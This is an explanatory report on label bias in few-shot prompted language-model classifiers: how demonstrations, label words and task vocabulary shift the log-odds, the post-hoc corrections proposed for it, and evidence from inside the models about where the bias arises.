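# Label bias in few-shot prompting of language models, and what correcting it costs in accuracy

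## What does it mean for a prompted model to be biased towards a label?

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. People can therefore use it as a classifier. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, they can write a few labelled reviews into the prompt, add the new review at the end, and see which label the model puts next. The model's weights stay the same, and only the prompt changes from task to task. This method is in-context learning, also called few-shot classification when the prompt contains a handful of examples.

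Few-shot prompting is popular where labelled data is scarce, but the model often gives certain answers a higher probability regardless of the input. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) calls this tendency label bias. Since 2021 researchers have proposed several corrections, most of them simple arithmetic on the model's output probabilities. These aim to stop the model from favouring one class over another, but whether they also make it more accurate depends on the model, the task and how common each class really is.

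### From a prompt to a label

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied the problem in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Their running example is about as short as a few-shot prompt can be:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are demonstrations. "Amazing." is the query, which is the text to classify. "Positive" and "Negative" are the label words. The prompt ends where the query's label belongs, so the model's next-token probabilities contain its answer.

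Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.60 and "Negative" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other tokens. We ignore the other tokens and divide the two label words' probabilities by their sum, 0.80, to get class probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction is the class with the higher probability, so the review is correctly classified as positive.

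Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, write the same rule for any number of classes:

predicted label = the *y* in the label set with the highest P(*y* | *x*, *C*)

Here *x* is the query and *C* is the context, meaning the demonstrations together with the template that holds them.

The same label word can appear as several different tokens, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, add up the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space. Long labels are harder to score because several may begin the same way. For example, the probability of the next token alone isn't enough to distinguish the classes card_arrived and card_declined. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, arrange such labels in a tree of tokens and run the model once for each step down the tree.

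One can also let the model write its answer instead of reading the probabilities. The two methods mostly agree for short answers. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) compared them in 1,502 conditions, using five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. In 88% of the conditions, the share of queries given the positive label differed by less than 0.10 between the two methods. The one lasting exception was a chat-tuned diffusion model. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several passes, while most language models write from left to right.

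### The part of the answer that ignores the query

With two labels, a single number holds everything the decision needs. Take the ratio of the two probabilities and then its logarithm:

*s*(*x*) = log [ P(positive | *x*, *C*) / P(negative | *x*, *C*) ]

These are the log-odds. They are zero when the model gives both labels the same probability, above zero when "positive" leads and below zero when "negative" does. For "Amazing." they come to log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. (The division by 0.80 drops out of the ratio, so it never affects the decision.)

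Now split that number in two:

*s*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) + *b*

The first part, *e*(*x*), changes with the query, while the second, *b*, is an offset that is the same for every review. In its simplest form, label bias is an offset with no basis in the task.

The table follows five invented reviews through a model with an offset of 0.8 towards "positive".

| Review | True label | Query part | Log-odds | Class probability of "positive" | Decision |
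|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | positive | +2.0 | +2.8 | 0.94 | positive |
| Pleasant enough. | positive | +0.3 | +1.1 | 0.75 | positive |
| A few good scenes, not many. | negative | −0.5 | +0.3 | 0.57 | positive (wrong) |
| Handsome but slow. | negative | −0.7 | +0.1 | 0.52 | positive (wrong) |
| Dull and far too long. | negative | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.23 | negative |

Without the offset, the sign of the query part would determine the label, and all five would be labelled correctly. With it, the two lukewarm negative reviews get positive scores and are mislabelled, while the clear cases are still labelled correctly. In general, a positive offset *b* flips exactly those queries whose query part lies between −*b* and zero, so the harm depends heavily on how many borderline texts a task contains.

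The errors are also all in one class. Class accuracy, the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly, falls from three in three to one in three for the negative reviews and stays perfect for the positive ones. When the offset rises to 2.5, the model labels every review in the table positive. Guo and Yuan call this extreme label collapse. They point out that a collapsed model still scores about 50% on a balanced two-class test, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that uses the text but is bad at the task.

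With more than two classes, each class has an offset of its own, and the label with the highest total wins.

The formula doesn't determine where the query part ends and the offset begins, since one could add any constant to *e* and subtract it from *b*. Measuring the offset therefore requires choosing a zero point. Zhao and colleagues replace "Amazing." with a content-free input, "N/A", and reason that an unbiased model should then split its probability evenly. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, which makes the offset log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48. Bhatt and Ivanova instead average each label's log-probability over real queries drawn equally from every class, and expect an unbiased model's averages to match. The two methods can give different offsets, and much of the disagreement over corrections is about which method to trust.

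Bayes' rule gives the offset a clearer meaning. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, use it to work out the gap between a model's log-odds and the true ones, and the gap splits into two terms. One depends on the query: the model misjudges how typical this text is of each class. The other does not:

log [ P(positive) / P(negative) ] − log [ P<sub>model</sub>(positive | *C*) / P<sub>model</sub>(negative | *C*) ]

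The first logarithm compares the classes' actual frequencies, and the second compares the probabilities the model assigns them from the prompt alone, before it sees a query. When the classes are equally common, the first logarithm is zero, leaving the offset with its sign reversed.

Zero offset is the right target only when the classes are equally common, or when one has decided to treat them as if they were. If four texts in five are negative, a good classifier should lean towards "negative" on the doubtful ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models adjust to a stated class balance. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts was AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should move the log-odds of every text by log 16, or 2.77. The base models moved by less than that,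 and most of the versions with further training as assistants moved by more. So models do respond to a stated class balance, but not by the right amount.

A prompted model's errors can come from an offset towards one label or from a failure to tell the classes apart. Signal detection theory, which Laubrock borrows from psychology, separates a judge's sensitivity (how well the evidence orders the cases) from the criterion (where the judge draws the line). An offset moves the line for all texts alike and leaves their order unchanged. In one sentiment prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, the order was excellent but the line was in the wrong place. Calling a review positive only when its class probability exceeded 0.68, instead of the usual 0.50, gave 94% accuracy. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes the general point that a model which ranks most positive texts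 above most negative ones needs only a better threshold. Laubrock also found the opposite case, in which several models' answers often ranked the AI texts as *less* AI-like than the human ones. No offset can cause or correct that error.

### Where the offset comes from

The decision rule has three ingredients, and Fei and colleagues attach one kind of label bias to each.

Vanilla-label bias is a model's tendency to predict a particular label word, such as "positive", regardless of the task or demonstrations. One possible cause is that the word appeared more often in the training data than the other label words.

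Context-label bias comes from the prompt's choice of demonstrations, their order, and the template. Contextual bias is the part of this caused by the choice, balance or order of the demonstrations. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely, for any bias from the prompt context. Of the older terms used by Zhao and colleagues, majority label bias and recency bias are contextual, while common token bias is vanilla.

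Fei and colleagues first identified the third and least obvious kind, domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the task. In their example, a model has to say from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. People mostly write medical notes about the sick, so the ordinary words of such notes appear with "sick" in the training data and push the model towards that label even when the patient is healthy. The effect can be large. With random English words as the query, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, showed no preference between "hate" and "neutral". With random words from a collection of tweets for hate-speech detection, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, an offset of about 2.9, even though the dataset's two classes are nearly the same size.

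The offset depends on the words of the query, but it is roughly constant within a task because the task's queries share a vocabulary. It changes if you use the same prompt on another collection of texts. The boundary between offset and evidence is blurry, though. A tweet with more hostile words than most gets a stronger pull towards "hate", and some of that pull is evidence that the tweet is hateful.

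The three kinds of bias combine into one number when the model chooses a label, but they differ in what one has to change to move that number. This matters for corrections that use "N/A" as an input, which can't reveal domain bias because "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary. The list of three is also incomplete. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) describes a bias that depends on how many tokens a label has. It could count as vanilla bias, since it comes from the label itself, but it would never show up if every label were a single token.

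### Two meanings of "calibration"

Many of the corrections in this literature have "calibration" in their name. Elsewhere in statistics and machine learning, a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues said in a footnote that they meant something else. They used the word as one would for a weighing scale, which is adjusted before use so that it reads zero when empty. Similarly, a calibrated model in their sense should give each label the same probability when the query is empty.

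They borrowed the mathematical form of confidence calibration, a linear adjustment of the output probabilities, but used it for a different purpose. Their method divides each class probability by the one that the content-free input received. In log-odds, that means subtracting a constant, which only moves the decision boundary. With GPT-3's 61.8% on "N/A", the review is classified as positive only if its log-odds exceed 0.48, meaning "Positive" is more than 1.62 times as probable as "Negative". Guo and Yuan put five such methods into the same form, "positive if the log-odds exceed a reference point", and the methods differ only in how they obtain the reference point. Gundem and colleagues show the same for several classes.

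Confidence calibration is separate from label bias, so a model can be biased but well calibrated, or unbiased but badly calibrated. A classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 51% for every review in a balanced test is right half the time, so its confidence is almost perfectly calibrated, but it is completely biased because it always predicts "positive". Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, notes that a model with no ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones can still get a perfect score on the standard measure of calibration error. Conversely, tripling all the log-odds of an unbiased, well-calibrated classifier makes it badly overconfident without changing any of its decisions, because every log-odds value keeps its sign. A class probability of 0.75, for example, becomes 0.96.

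The two faults often occur together because an offset distorts the probabilities as well as the labels, but correcting one doesn't correct the other. Dhar and colleagues criticize the bias corrections for aiming at accuracy and neglecting confidence. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing computer failures from their logs, similarly cautions that a lopsided rate of positive predictions does not measure probabilistic calibration. "Post-hoc correction", or just "correction", is a clearer name for moving the boundary after the model has produced its probabilities. From here on, this report uses "calibration" only in the names of methods or in the phrase "confidence calibration".

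### Label bias and bias against people

"Bias" in language models more often brings to mind prejudice than label bias. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025), following earlier work, defines social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes between social groups, rooted in history and in unequal power. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) turns this idea into a test that keeps the relevant facts of a case fixed, changes only the signs of group membership (a name, a school, a postcode), and checks whether the response changes.

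A model with label bias can pass that test because its offset favours a *label* and adds the same amount to that label's log-odds for everyone. Some confusion is understandable, since Reif and Schwartz adapted their measures of label bias partly from fairness research, replacing social groups with classes.

Label bias can still harm some social groups more than others when the label decides something about a person and the offset affects groups unequally. This can happen even if the offset is the same for everyone, when one group has more borderline cases or more members who truly belong to the class that the offset works against. The errors then fall mostly on that group, although nothing in the model responds to group membership. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* allows for such a case, noting that a model may be unfair without showing social bias. The harm would be what *PBBQ* (2025),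 a Persian-language test of social bias, calls allocational, meaning that people lose out because of how a system operates, whether or not it says anything demeaning about them.

Domain-label bias can lead more directly to social bias in the ordinary sense. If a group writes differently from others, its vocabulary can shift the offset for its members alone. Two people with the same case can then get different labels because of how they write.

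## How do the demonstrations and label words shift the answer?

The offset in a prompted model's log-odds depends on the demonstrations, the vocabulary of the task and the label words. To separate these influences, researchers change one while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed, and measure how the answers change. Zhao and colleagues began this work with experiments on GPT-3 in 2021, and later studies support some of their findings and complicate others.

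### Reordering the same examples

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four labelled reviews from SST-2, a standard collection of film reviews with about as many positive texts as negative ones. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with each set in all 24 possible orders. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results then known. The spread stayed large with 16 examples in the prompt and could stay large in bigger versions of GPT-3 too.

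Newer models seem to vary less in accuracy. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-5 Nano, on topic classification, multiple-choice questions and mathematics. For each task they took ten sets of demonstrations and put each set into ten random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2.0 implies a gap of about 8 points between the best and worst of 24 orders, compared with 39 points in the GPT-3 example.

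That comparison somewhat exaggerates the progress, because the GPT-3 figure is a striking case and the newer one is an average. The classification prompts of Li and colleagues also held between 8 and 28 demonstrations instead of four. Order still affects some newer models more than others. GPT-5 Nano had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across orders, a higher figure than 11 of the 14 open models had.

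A good order is easy to find with enough labelled data. On the classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 random orders on a development set was enough to get over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled examples were enough to compare them. But people use few-shot prompts because they are short of labelled data, and someone with 250 labelled examples no longer is. Li and colleagues also found that the best order, when moved between two mathematics datasets, did about as well as a random one.

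### More examples of one label

To find out why order mattered so much to GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues varied the sequence of labels in four-example prompts and counted how often the model answered "Positive" on a balanced set of reviews. When one label was more common in the prompt, GPT-3 mostly gave that label (majority label bias). When the prompt was balanced but ended with two negative examples, it strongly favoured "Negative" (recency bias). Recency bias could also outweigh majority label bias. When three positive examples were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the answers were "Negative".

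The same biases appeared in questions of fact, where the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". With four solved examples in the prompt, 50.2% of GPT-3's answers repeated one of the four example answers, while only 24.7% of the correct answers did. GPT-3 overused the first two example answers by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16. In topic classification, adding one example to a prompt that had none lowered average accuracy on DBPedia, a 14-topic dataset, from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model kept repeating that example's class.

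Reif and Schwartz ran a much broader test, on 197 two-class tasks with eight demonstrations per prompt. For each task they built ten prompts, two at each of five label splits (4–4, 5–3, 6–2, 7–1 and 8–0). At each unbalanced split, the two prompts favored different labels. They tested Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and measured how unevenly each model performed across the two classes by dividing the standard deviation of the class accuracies by the overall accuracy. On average this unevenness hardly changed until one label had only one example or none, and performance followed the same pattern. Versions further trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to the split than the base models.

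This looks like a contradiction of the GPT-3 result, but the two are easier to reconcile than they seem. In a prompt with four demonstrations, any imbalance at all leaves one label with at most one example, so Zhao and colleagues only ever tested unbalanced prompts in the range where Reif and Schwartz also found an effect. It may be that the number of examples for the rarer label matters more than its share. A 3–1 split and a 6–2 split have the same proportions, but only the second gives the model two examples of the rarer label. (Model size and training differ between the studies too, so this is a guess.)

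Averaging can also hide the effect of label imbalance. Suppose that other causes give a model an offset of 1.0 towards label A, and that a 6–2 split pushes the log-odds by 0.6 towards whichever label is more common in the prompt. The offset is then 1.6 for the prompt with more A examples and 0.4 for the prompt with more B examples. Their average is 1.0, the same as without the imbalance. If an 8–0 split pushes by 2.0, the offsets become 3.0 and −1.0, and their average size, ignoring sign, rises to 2.0. We'd therefore expect a curve that stays flat and then climbs even if every extra example moved the answers by a similar amount. The measures that Reif and Schwartz used aren't log-odds, so the cancellation would only be approximate. Their result shows that moderate imbalance does little harm on average across tasks, but it could still change the answers.

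Tests that track the direction of the change do find a gradual shift. *BiasICL* (2025) gave medical images to models that accept images and text, and raised the share of demonstrations with a positive diagnosis while keeping their total number constant. The share of positive answers rose almost in a straight line, both for malignancy in skin images and for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, apart from two outliers when every chest X-ray example was positive. The effect may be larger on difficult tasks, because when a model can't tell much from the images, most of its log-odds lie near zero and a modest shift changes the sign of many of them.

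*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested whether six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters could tell if a short description fitted a dog or a cat, after eight demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations labelled "cat" rose from four (balanced) to eight, every model's accuracy on the dog descriptions fell, from between 51% and 86% to 12% or lower. The decline was gradual in most models, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped from 42% with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight.

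Always answering "cat" after eight "cat" labels could be sensible, since the task might have a constant answer. To test this, Liu replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense tokens such as "foo" and "vex", which left no constant answer to infer. Four models still put 42% to 67% of their probability on the nonsense tokens and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu's explanation is that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of permitted answers. This fits the sudden drop in Qwen3-8B, since "dog" is on the list with seven "cat" labels but not with eight. Prompt format also matters. In one chat-tuned model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using the proper chat format shrank the accuracy gap to 18 points.

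A prompt with a single demonstration is always at this extreme, because it shows only one label. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested such prompts on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the share of predictions that would have to change class for the mix of predicted labels to match the true mix. On a balanced three-class dataset, this share is 0.67 when the model gives every query the same label. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 0.26 with no demonstrations, 0.28 after one "entailment" example and 0.61 after one "neutral" example, so a single example brought the model close to label collapse. For Gemma-2-9B, the same "neutral" example raised the share only from 0.01 to 0.12. The instructions listed all the permitted labels, which may have helped.

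The label of the single example made a significant difference on at least one dataset for four of five instruction-tuned models, the exception being Mistral. More demonstrations can remove the problem. Phi-4-mini gave nearly every input the same label on a three-class task with up to five demonstrations, but reached 81% accuracy with 15. It did not default to one label on a two-class task of the same kind.

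Scale and instruction tuning appear to reduce the majority effect as well. In a four-demonstration sentiment test, *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker link between the more common label and the model's answers in the larger and instruction-tuned models of the open Salamandra family. But no label ratio is safe for every model. Earlier work that Guo and Yuan cite found that the amount of skew a model can withstand in its prompt varies widely across models and tasks.

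### Which examples go in the prompt

Prompts can also differ in bias because of what the examples themselves contain. Reif and Schwartz gave three models five different sets of eight demonstrations for each of 279 tasks. They then asked how the results would look if one could pick the best or worst set for every task after seeing the scores. For the base version of Llama-2 7B, the best sets gave an average F1 score of 0.57 and the worst gave 0.36. (F1 combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it names that class.)

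The worst-performing sets also had the most uneven accuracy across classes, with a standard deviation 1.08 times the overall accuracy, compared with 0.38 times for the best sets. Across the prompts, this measure of unevenness had a correlation of −0.74 with performance. Reif and Schwartz conclude that when a model classifies badly, the cause is often a prompt that makes its bias worse.

Part of that correlation is built into the measure, though. Because it divides by overall accuracy, a weak prompt scores as more uneven even when its class accuracies are no further apart. A standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 0.25 at 80% accuracy and 0.40 at 50%. The other measure avoids this by using the distance between the model's average class probabilities and an even split. Its correlation with performance was only −0.30. Choosing the set with the most even probabilities for each task gave an F1 of 0.46,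 slightly below the average of 0.47 for all sets. Choosing the set with the most even class accuracies gave 0.55, nearly as good as choosing by performance directly. So a prompt that spreads its probability evenly isn't necessarily a good one, and finding the prompt with even class accuracies requires labelled test data.

### The words of the task

The vocabulary of the queries can shift the answer more than the demonstrations and label words do. Fei and colleagues measured this domain-label bias by comparing the class probabilities for random English words with those for random words from the dataset, using strings as long as the dataset's average text. Random strings have no meaning to classify, so any difference comes from the vocabulary. The size of the bias is half the sum of the absolute differences, which can range from 0 to 1. For GPT-J on the hate-speech tweets, it is 0.45.

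Across 24 datasets, detection tasks, such as finding hate speech, had the largest domain-label bias, and natural language inference had the smallest. Among sentiment tasks, film reviews showed little bias, while financial statements and lines of poetry, which are rarer kinds of text, showed much more. The amount of bias in each dataset was highly correlated across GPT-J and four versions of GPT-3, so the bias seems to depend a lot on the data and the label words, not just on the particular model.

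On the datasets with the most domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing, whichever demonstrations it was given. It classified most of the tweets in the hate-speech dataset as hateful. More demonstrations didn't help. On three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-J's average F1 was 56% with no demonstrations, 51% with eight and 54% with 16. GPT-3's scores followed the same pattern but were slightly lower. Larger versions of GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters, did no better than small ones on tasks like these.

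The random-word test shows that vocabulary alone can produce a strong preference for a label, but it doesn't show that the preference comes only from ordinary usage. Fei and colleagues point out that detection datasets often deliberately include hard cases, such as tweets that look hateful but aren't. In such a dataset, hostile words are as common in the harmless texts as in the hateful ones, so a link between hostile words and "hate" that would help on everyday text instead pushes the model toward "hate" on both.

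Domain-label bias depends on an association between the query's words and the label's, so choosing label words unrelated to the task can remove it. Fei and colleagues tried this on the hate-speech data with "favor" and "against", and with "X" and "Y". The domain-label bias almost vanished, and GPT-J's uncorrected scores improved. But once they corrected the output for the bias, the original words "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results, because the associations that bias the model also carry useful knowledge about the task, which is lost with "X" and "Y". Surprisingly, "X" and "Y" did better than "favor" and "against" after the same correction, so a label that seems natural to a person isn't always a good one for the model.

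### The label words themselves

GPT-3 was also biased toward some label words even without demonstrations. In the DBPedia test of Zhao and colleagues, where all 14 topics were equally common, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict labels that were more common on the web (correlation 0.67), which Zhao and colleagues called common token bias.

Using letters as labels doesn't eliminate bias either. Reif and Schwartz identified 18 tasks whose labels are interchangeable, such as the options A to D of a multiple-choice question. Models were mostly less biased on these than on tasks in general, especially with few or no demonstrations. But accuracy still differed substantially between classes, and instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations were often *more* biased on the interchangeable labels.

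Guo and Yuan did the most detailed study of label words, testing 20 pairs on their five models. Three were diffusion models (LLaDA-Base, iLLaDA-Base and LLaDA-Instruct) and two generated text from left to right (Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen3.5-Base). The texts came from film reviews or a safety dataset. For ten of the pairs, they used the same reviews every time and changed only the label words, so a positive review might be labeled "strong", "fast" or "ancient". Each test used 200 queries, half from each class, and between 4 and 30 demonstrations.

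They ordered the demonstrations, which were examples of the first label (P) or the second (N), in four ways: alternating (PNPN), grouped (all the Ps, then all the Ns), blocked (runs of up to three, as in PPPNNN) and shuffled. All four had equal numbers of Ps and Ns whenever the number of demonstrations was even. The table shows the percentage of queries that received the first label with eight alternating demonstrations. An unbiased model would give that label to about 50% of queries.

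| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA-Base | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| strong / weak | 49 | 48 | 47 | 59 | 48 |
| positive / negative | 89 | 50 | 90 | 91 | 88 |
| safe / unsafe | 35 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| true / false | 41 | 0 | 96 | 88 | 58 |
| fast / slow | 100 | 49 | 100 | 95 | 53 |
| ancient / modern | 93 | 65 | 100 | 98 | 55 |

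When the labels were "circle" and "square", more than 80% of the answers were "circle" in 170 of 172 tests, across all models, arrangements and numbers of demonstrations. "Strong" and "weak" were the only pair that worked for all five models. Whether most of the other pairs worked depended on the model. Llama-3 collapsed on 13 of the 18 pairs for which Guo and Yuan could read its answers reliably, and Qwen3.5 collapsed on 7 of 20.

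It isn't obvious in advance which label words will cause a collapse. Word frequency didn't predict its direction. In 14 collapsed cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the model favored the more common word in seven. This weakens the frequency explanation of common token bias, although the GPT-3 correlation came from a choice among 14 topics rather than between two. The model's preference with no demonstrations was a better predictor, matching the direction of collapse in 33 of 45 cases. Token count doesn't explain the collapses either, because "new" and "old" are one token each in all five models, and four of the models still answered "old" almost regardless of the text.

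The row for "positive" and "negative" deserves some suspicion. Llama-3 scored around 50% on film reviews with ordinary label words and balanced demonstrations, while a much smaller GPT-3 reached 93% on the same dataset with its demonstrations in the best order. The prompts were usable, since iLLaDA scored between 87% and 96% on them. But Guo and Yuan used one template and one pool of demonstrations for each pair, with no instructions, and they report that an earlier version with an extra space after "Answer:" biased the answers in a different direction. The table is good evidence that label words alone can determine whether a prompt works, but weaker evidence of how often a carefully written prompt would fail.

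Collapse also occurred with four classes. Guo and Yuan sorted news stories into four topics using 12 different sets of label words. When the words were unrelated to the topics, such as colours or seasons, the models gave one label to at least 70% of the queries in 219 of 480 tests with 12 or more demonstrations. The worst set was "north", "south", "east" and "west". All three LLaDA-family models collapsed to "west" in every one of these tests. Words related to the topics did better, but unexpectedly, the loosely related set "war", "victory", "profit" and "discovery" produced less collapse on average than sets that named the topics outright. When the researchers repeated 16 of the tests with a different pool of demonstrations, 15 gave the same result on whether the model collapsed, so in these cases at least, the result didn't depend on a few unlucky examples.

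### Balanced prompts with unbalanced answers

Many people balance the demonstrations in the hope of balancing the answers. To see why this can fail, we can write the offset as a sum over its three sources:

*b* = *b*<sub>words</sub> + *b*<sub>task</sub> + *b*<sub>demonstrations</sub>

Balancing the prompt changes only the third part. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the label words add 1.2 to the log-odds of "circle" over "square", the task contributes nothing, and each demonstration pushes the log-odds by 0.3 towards its own label. Four demonstrations of each label then cancel out and leave the full +1.2. Bringing the offset to zero would take an unbalanced prompt, with six "square" demonstrations and two "circle" ones.

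The third part may not cancel even when there are equal numbers of positive and negative demonstrations. If later demonstrations count for more, say with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in order, the balanced prompt PPNN contributes 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.4, and NNPP contributes +0.4. The content of the demonstrations also matters, because four glowing reviews won't shift the answer by the same amount as four lukewarm ones.

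In real models, the effects don't add up this simply. With no demonstrations, iLLaDA slightly favoured "safe" over "unsafe". With four or more, it labelled everything "unsafe" under every arrangement, even though the demonstrations had equal or nearly equal numbers of each label.

The order of the demonstrations alone can decide which label a model favors. With alternating demonstrations, LLaDA-Base, LLaDA-Instruct and Llama-3 answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When Guo and Yuan grouped the same demonstrations, all five models switched to "modern", answering "ancient" for only 7% to 17% of the queries. With blocks of three, the two diffusion base models split evenly between the labels. Results for this pair also changed between versions of the researchers' template and code, so the exact figures are fragile. But a similar reversal occurred with another pair, where LLaDA-Instruct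 answered "cat" for at least 82% of queries with alternating demonstrations and at most 17% with grouped ones.

The grouped prompts end with a run of "modern" examples, so recency bias could explain the switch to "modern". It can't explain why the alternating prompts, which also end with a "modern" example, produce "ancient". Guo and Yuan noticed the same thing when they varied the number of alternating demonstrations. An odd number ends on the first label and includes one extra example of it, so both recency and majority bias predict more answers with that label. Wherever results for odd and even numbers differed, the models gave that label less often with odd numbers. Guo and Yuan don't explain this. The model may be continuing the pattern, since the next label after P, N, P, N is P. That would match the direction of the shift in each case they describe and explain why the effect never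 appeared with grouped demonstrations, but nobody has tested it on these models.

Random orders have no such pattern, and they gave more consistent results. For each of six combinations of model and label words, Guo and Yuan drew ten new shuffles of eight demonstrations. In all 60 cases, the model favoured the same label as it had with the original shuffle. This may be one reason Li and colleagues, who also used random orders, found that reordering usually changed accuracy by only a few points.

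Shuffling doesn't remove the bias, however, and no arrangement was safest overall. Averaged over label words, grouping made the answers more lopsided than alternating in three of the five models and less lopsided in the other two. iLLaDA labeled 43% of queries "clean" instead of "toxic" when the demonstrations alternated, 18% when they were shuffled, and 1% when they were grouped.

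## What inside the model produces the bias?

With open-weight models, researchers can look at the parts that compute the label scores and switch some of them off to see how the answers change. They have found parts that raise a label word's score regardless of the prompt, parts that raise the score of the most recent label and, more surprisingly, parts that lower the score of the most recent label.

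### How a label gets its score

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for every token in the prompt. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each of a few dozen layers adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the answer position by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. These scores determine the probabilities.

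Each layer adds to the residual stream in two ways. First, its attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights that sum to one to the positions it can attend to, then copies a weighted average of the information from those positions. The layer's feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

Each layer only adds its output to those of earlier layers, so researchers can split the log-odds between two labels into a contribution from each part of the model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did this for Qwen3-4B, and the contributions summed to the model's log-odds with an average error of 0.045. A label offset must therefore come from parts whose contributions favour one label and barely change with the query. A part can also act indirectly, by changing what later parts compute, so researchers also need to switch parts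 off to measure these effects.

### A standing preference for certain words

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for the preference for particular label words in the feed-forward layers of Llama-2 7B. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of many fixed vectors:

FFN(*x*) = *m*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + …

Training fixes the vectors *v*, so the prompt affects only the coefficients *m*. Multiplying a vector by the output matrix gives the score it would add to each word if its coefficient were 1. Suppose a vector scores "positive" 1.5 higher than "negative", and its coefficient is 0.4. If we ignore a scaling step at the end of the model, the vector adds 0.6 to the log-odds of "positive" over "negative". That 0.6 is part of the offset if the coefficient is 0.4 for every review, but the vector is contributing evidence about the review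 if the coefficient is 0.8 for good reviews and zero for bad ones.

Zhou and colleagues selected the vectors whose ten highest-scoring words included label words, and added up the scores for each label word without running any prompt. "Positive" had a higher total than "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often on film reviews when given no demonstrations. Both gaps were wider for "good" and "bad". With "satisfied" and "disappointed", the negative word had the higher total and was the more frequent answer.

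The match is close, but it covers only three pairs of words, and the totals leave out the coefficients. A vector that the model hardly ever uses therefore counts as much as one it uses on every review. In Llama-2 a coefficient can also be negative, so a vector that would otherwise raise a word's score lowers it. The totals show that the weights lean in the same direction as the bias, but not that this lean causes the model's answers.

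Guo and Yuan used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, to see where the gap between two label words first appears. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the gap stayed near zero until the last few of 32 layers. In LLaDA-Base, some pairs, including "circle" and "square", had a large gap before the first layer, while for others it appeared late. Guo and Yuan conclude that the bias is set at or before the output layer and that the layers in between don't correct it.

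Locating the bias "at or before the output layer" rules out very little, since no layer comes after that one. A gap that appears late may also have an earlier cause. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed 0.66 of the correct label's 0.68 lead, but these heads used information gathered by heads in earlier layers. The logit lens shows when a preference takes a form that the output matrix can convert into logits, which may be well after the preference has formed.

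The better evidence for a standing preference is that it usually predicts the direction of label collapse (in 33 of 45 cases). When Guo and Yuan also removed the query, leaving just "Answer:", the preference still matched the direction of collapse in 28 of 37 cases. When the preference without demonstrations was larger than 1 in log-odds, it matched in 24 of 29 cases.

Word frequency predicted correctly in 7 of 14 cases, which is no better than chance. But 14 cases are too few to dismiss it, since the result is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 77%. Guo and Yuan later added label pairs that gave nine more cases of collapse, and in seven of these the preference at the output was for the *rarer* word. The preference therefore seems to reflect more than how common each word is.

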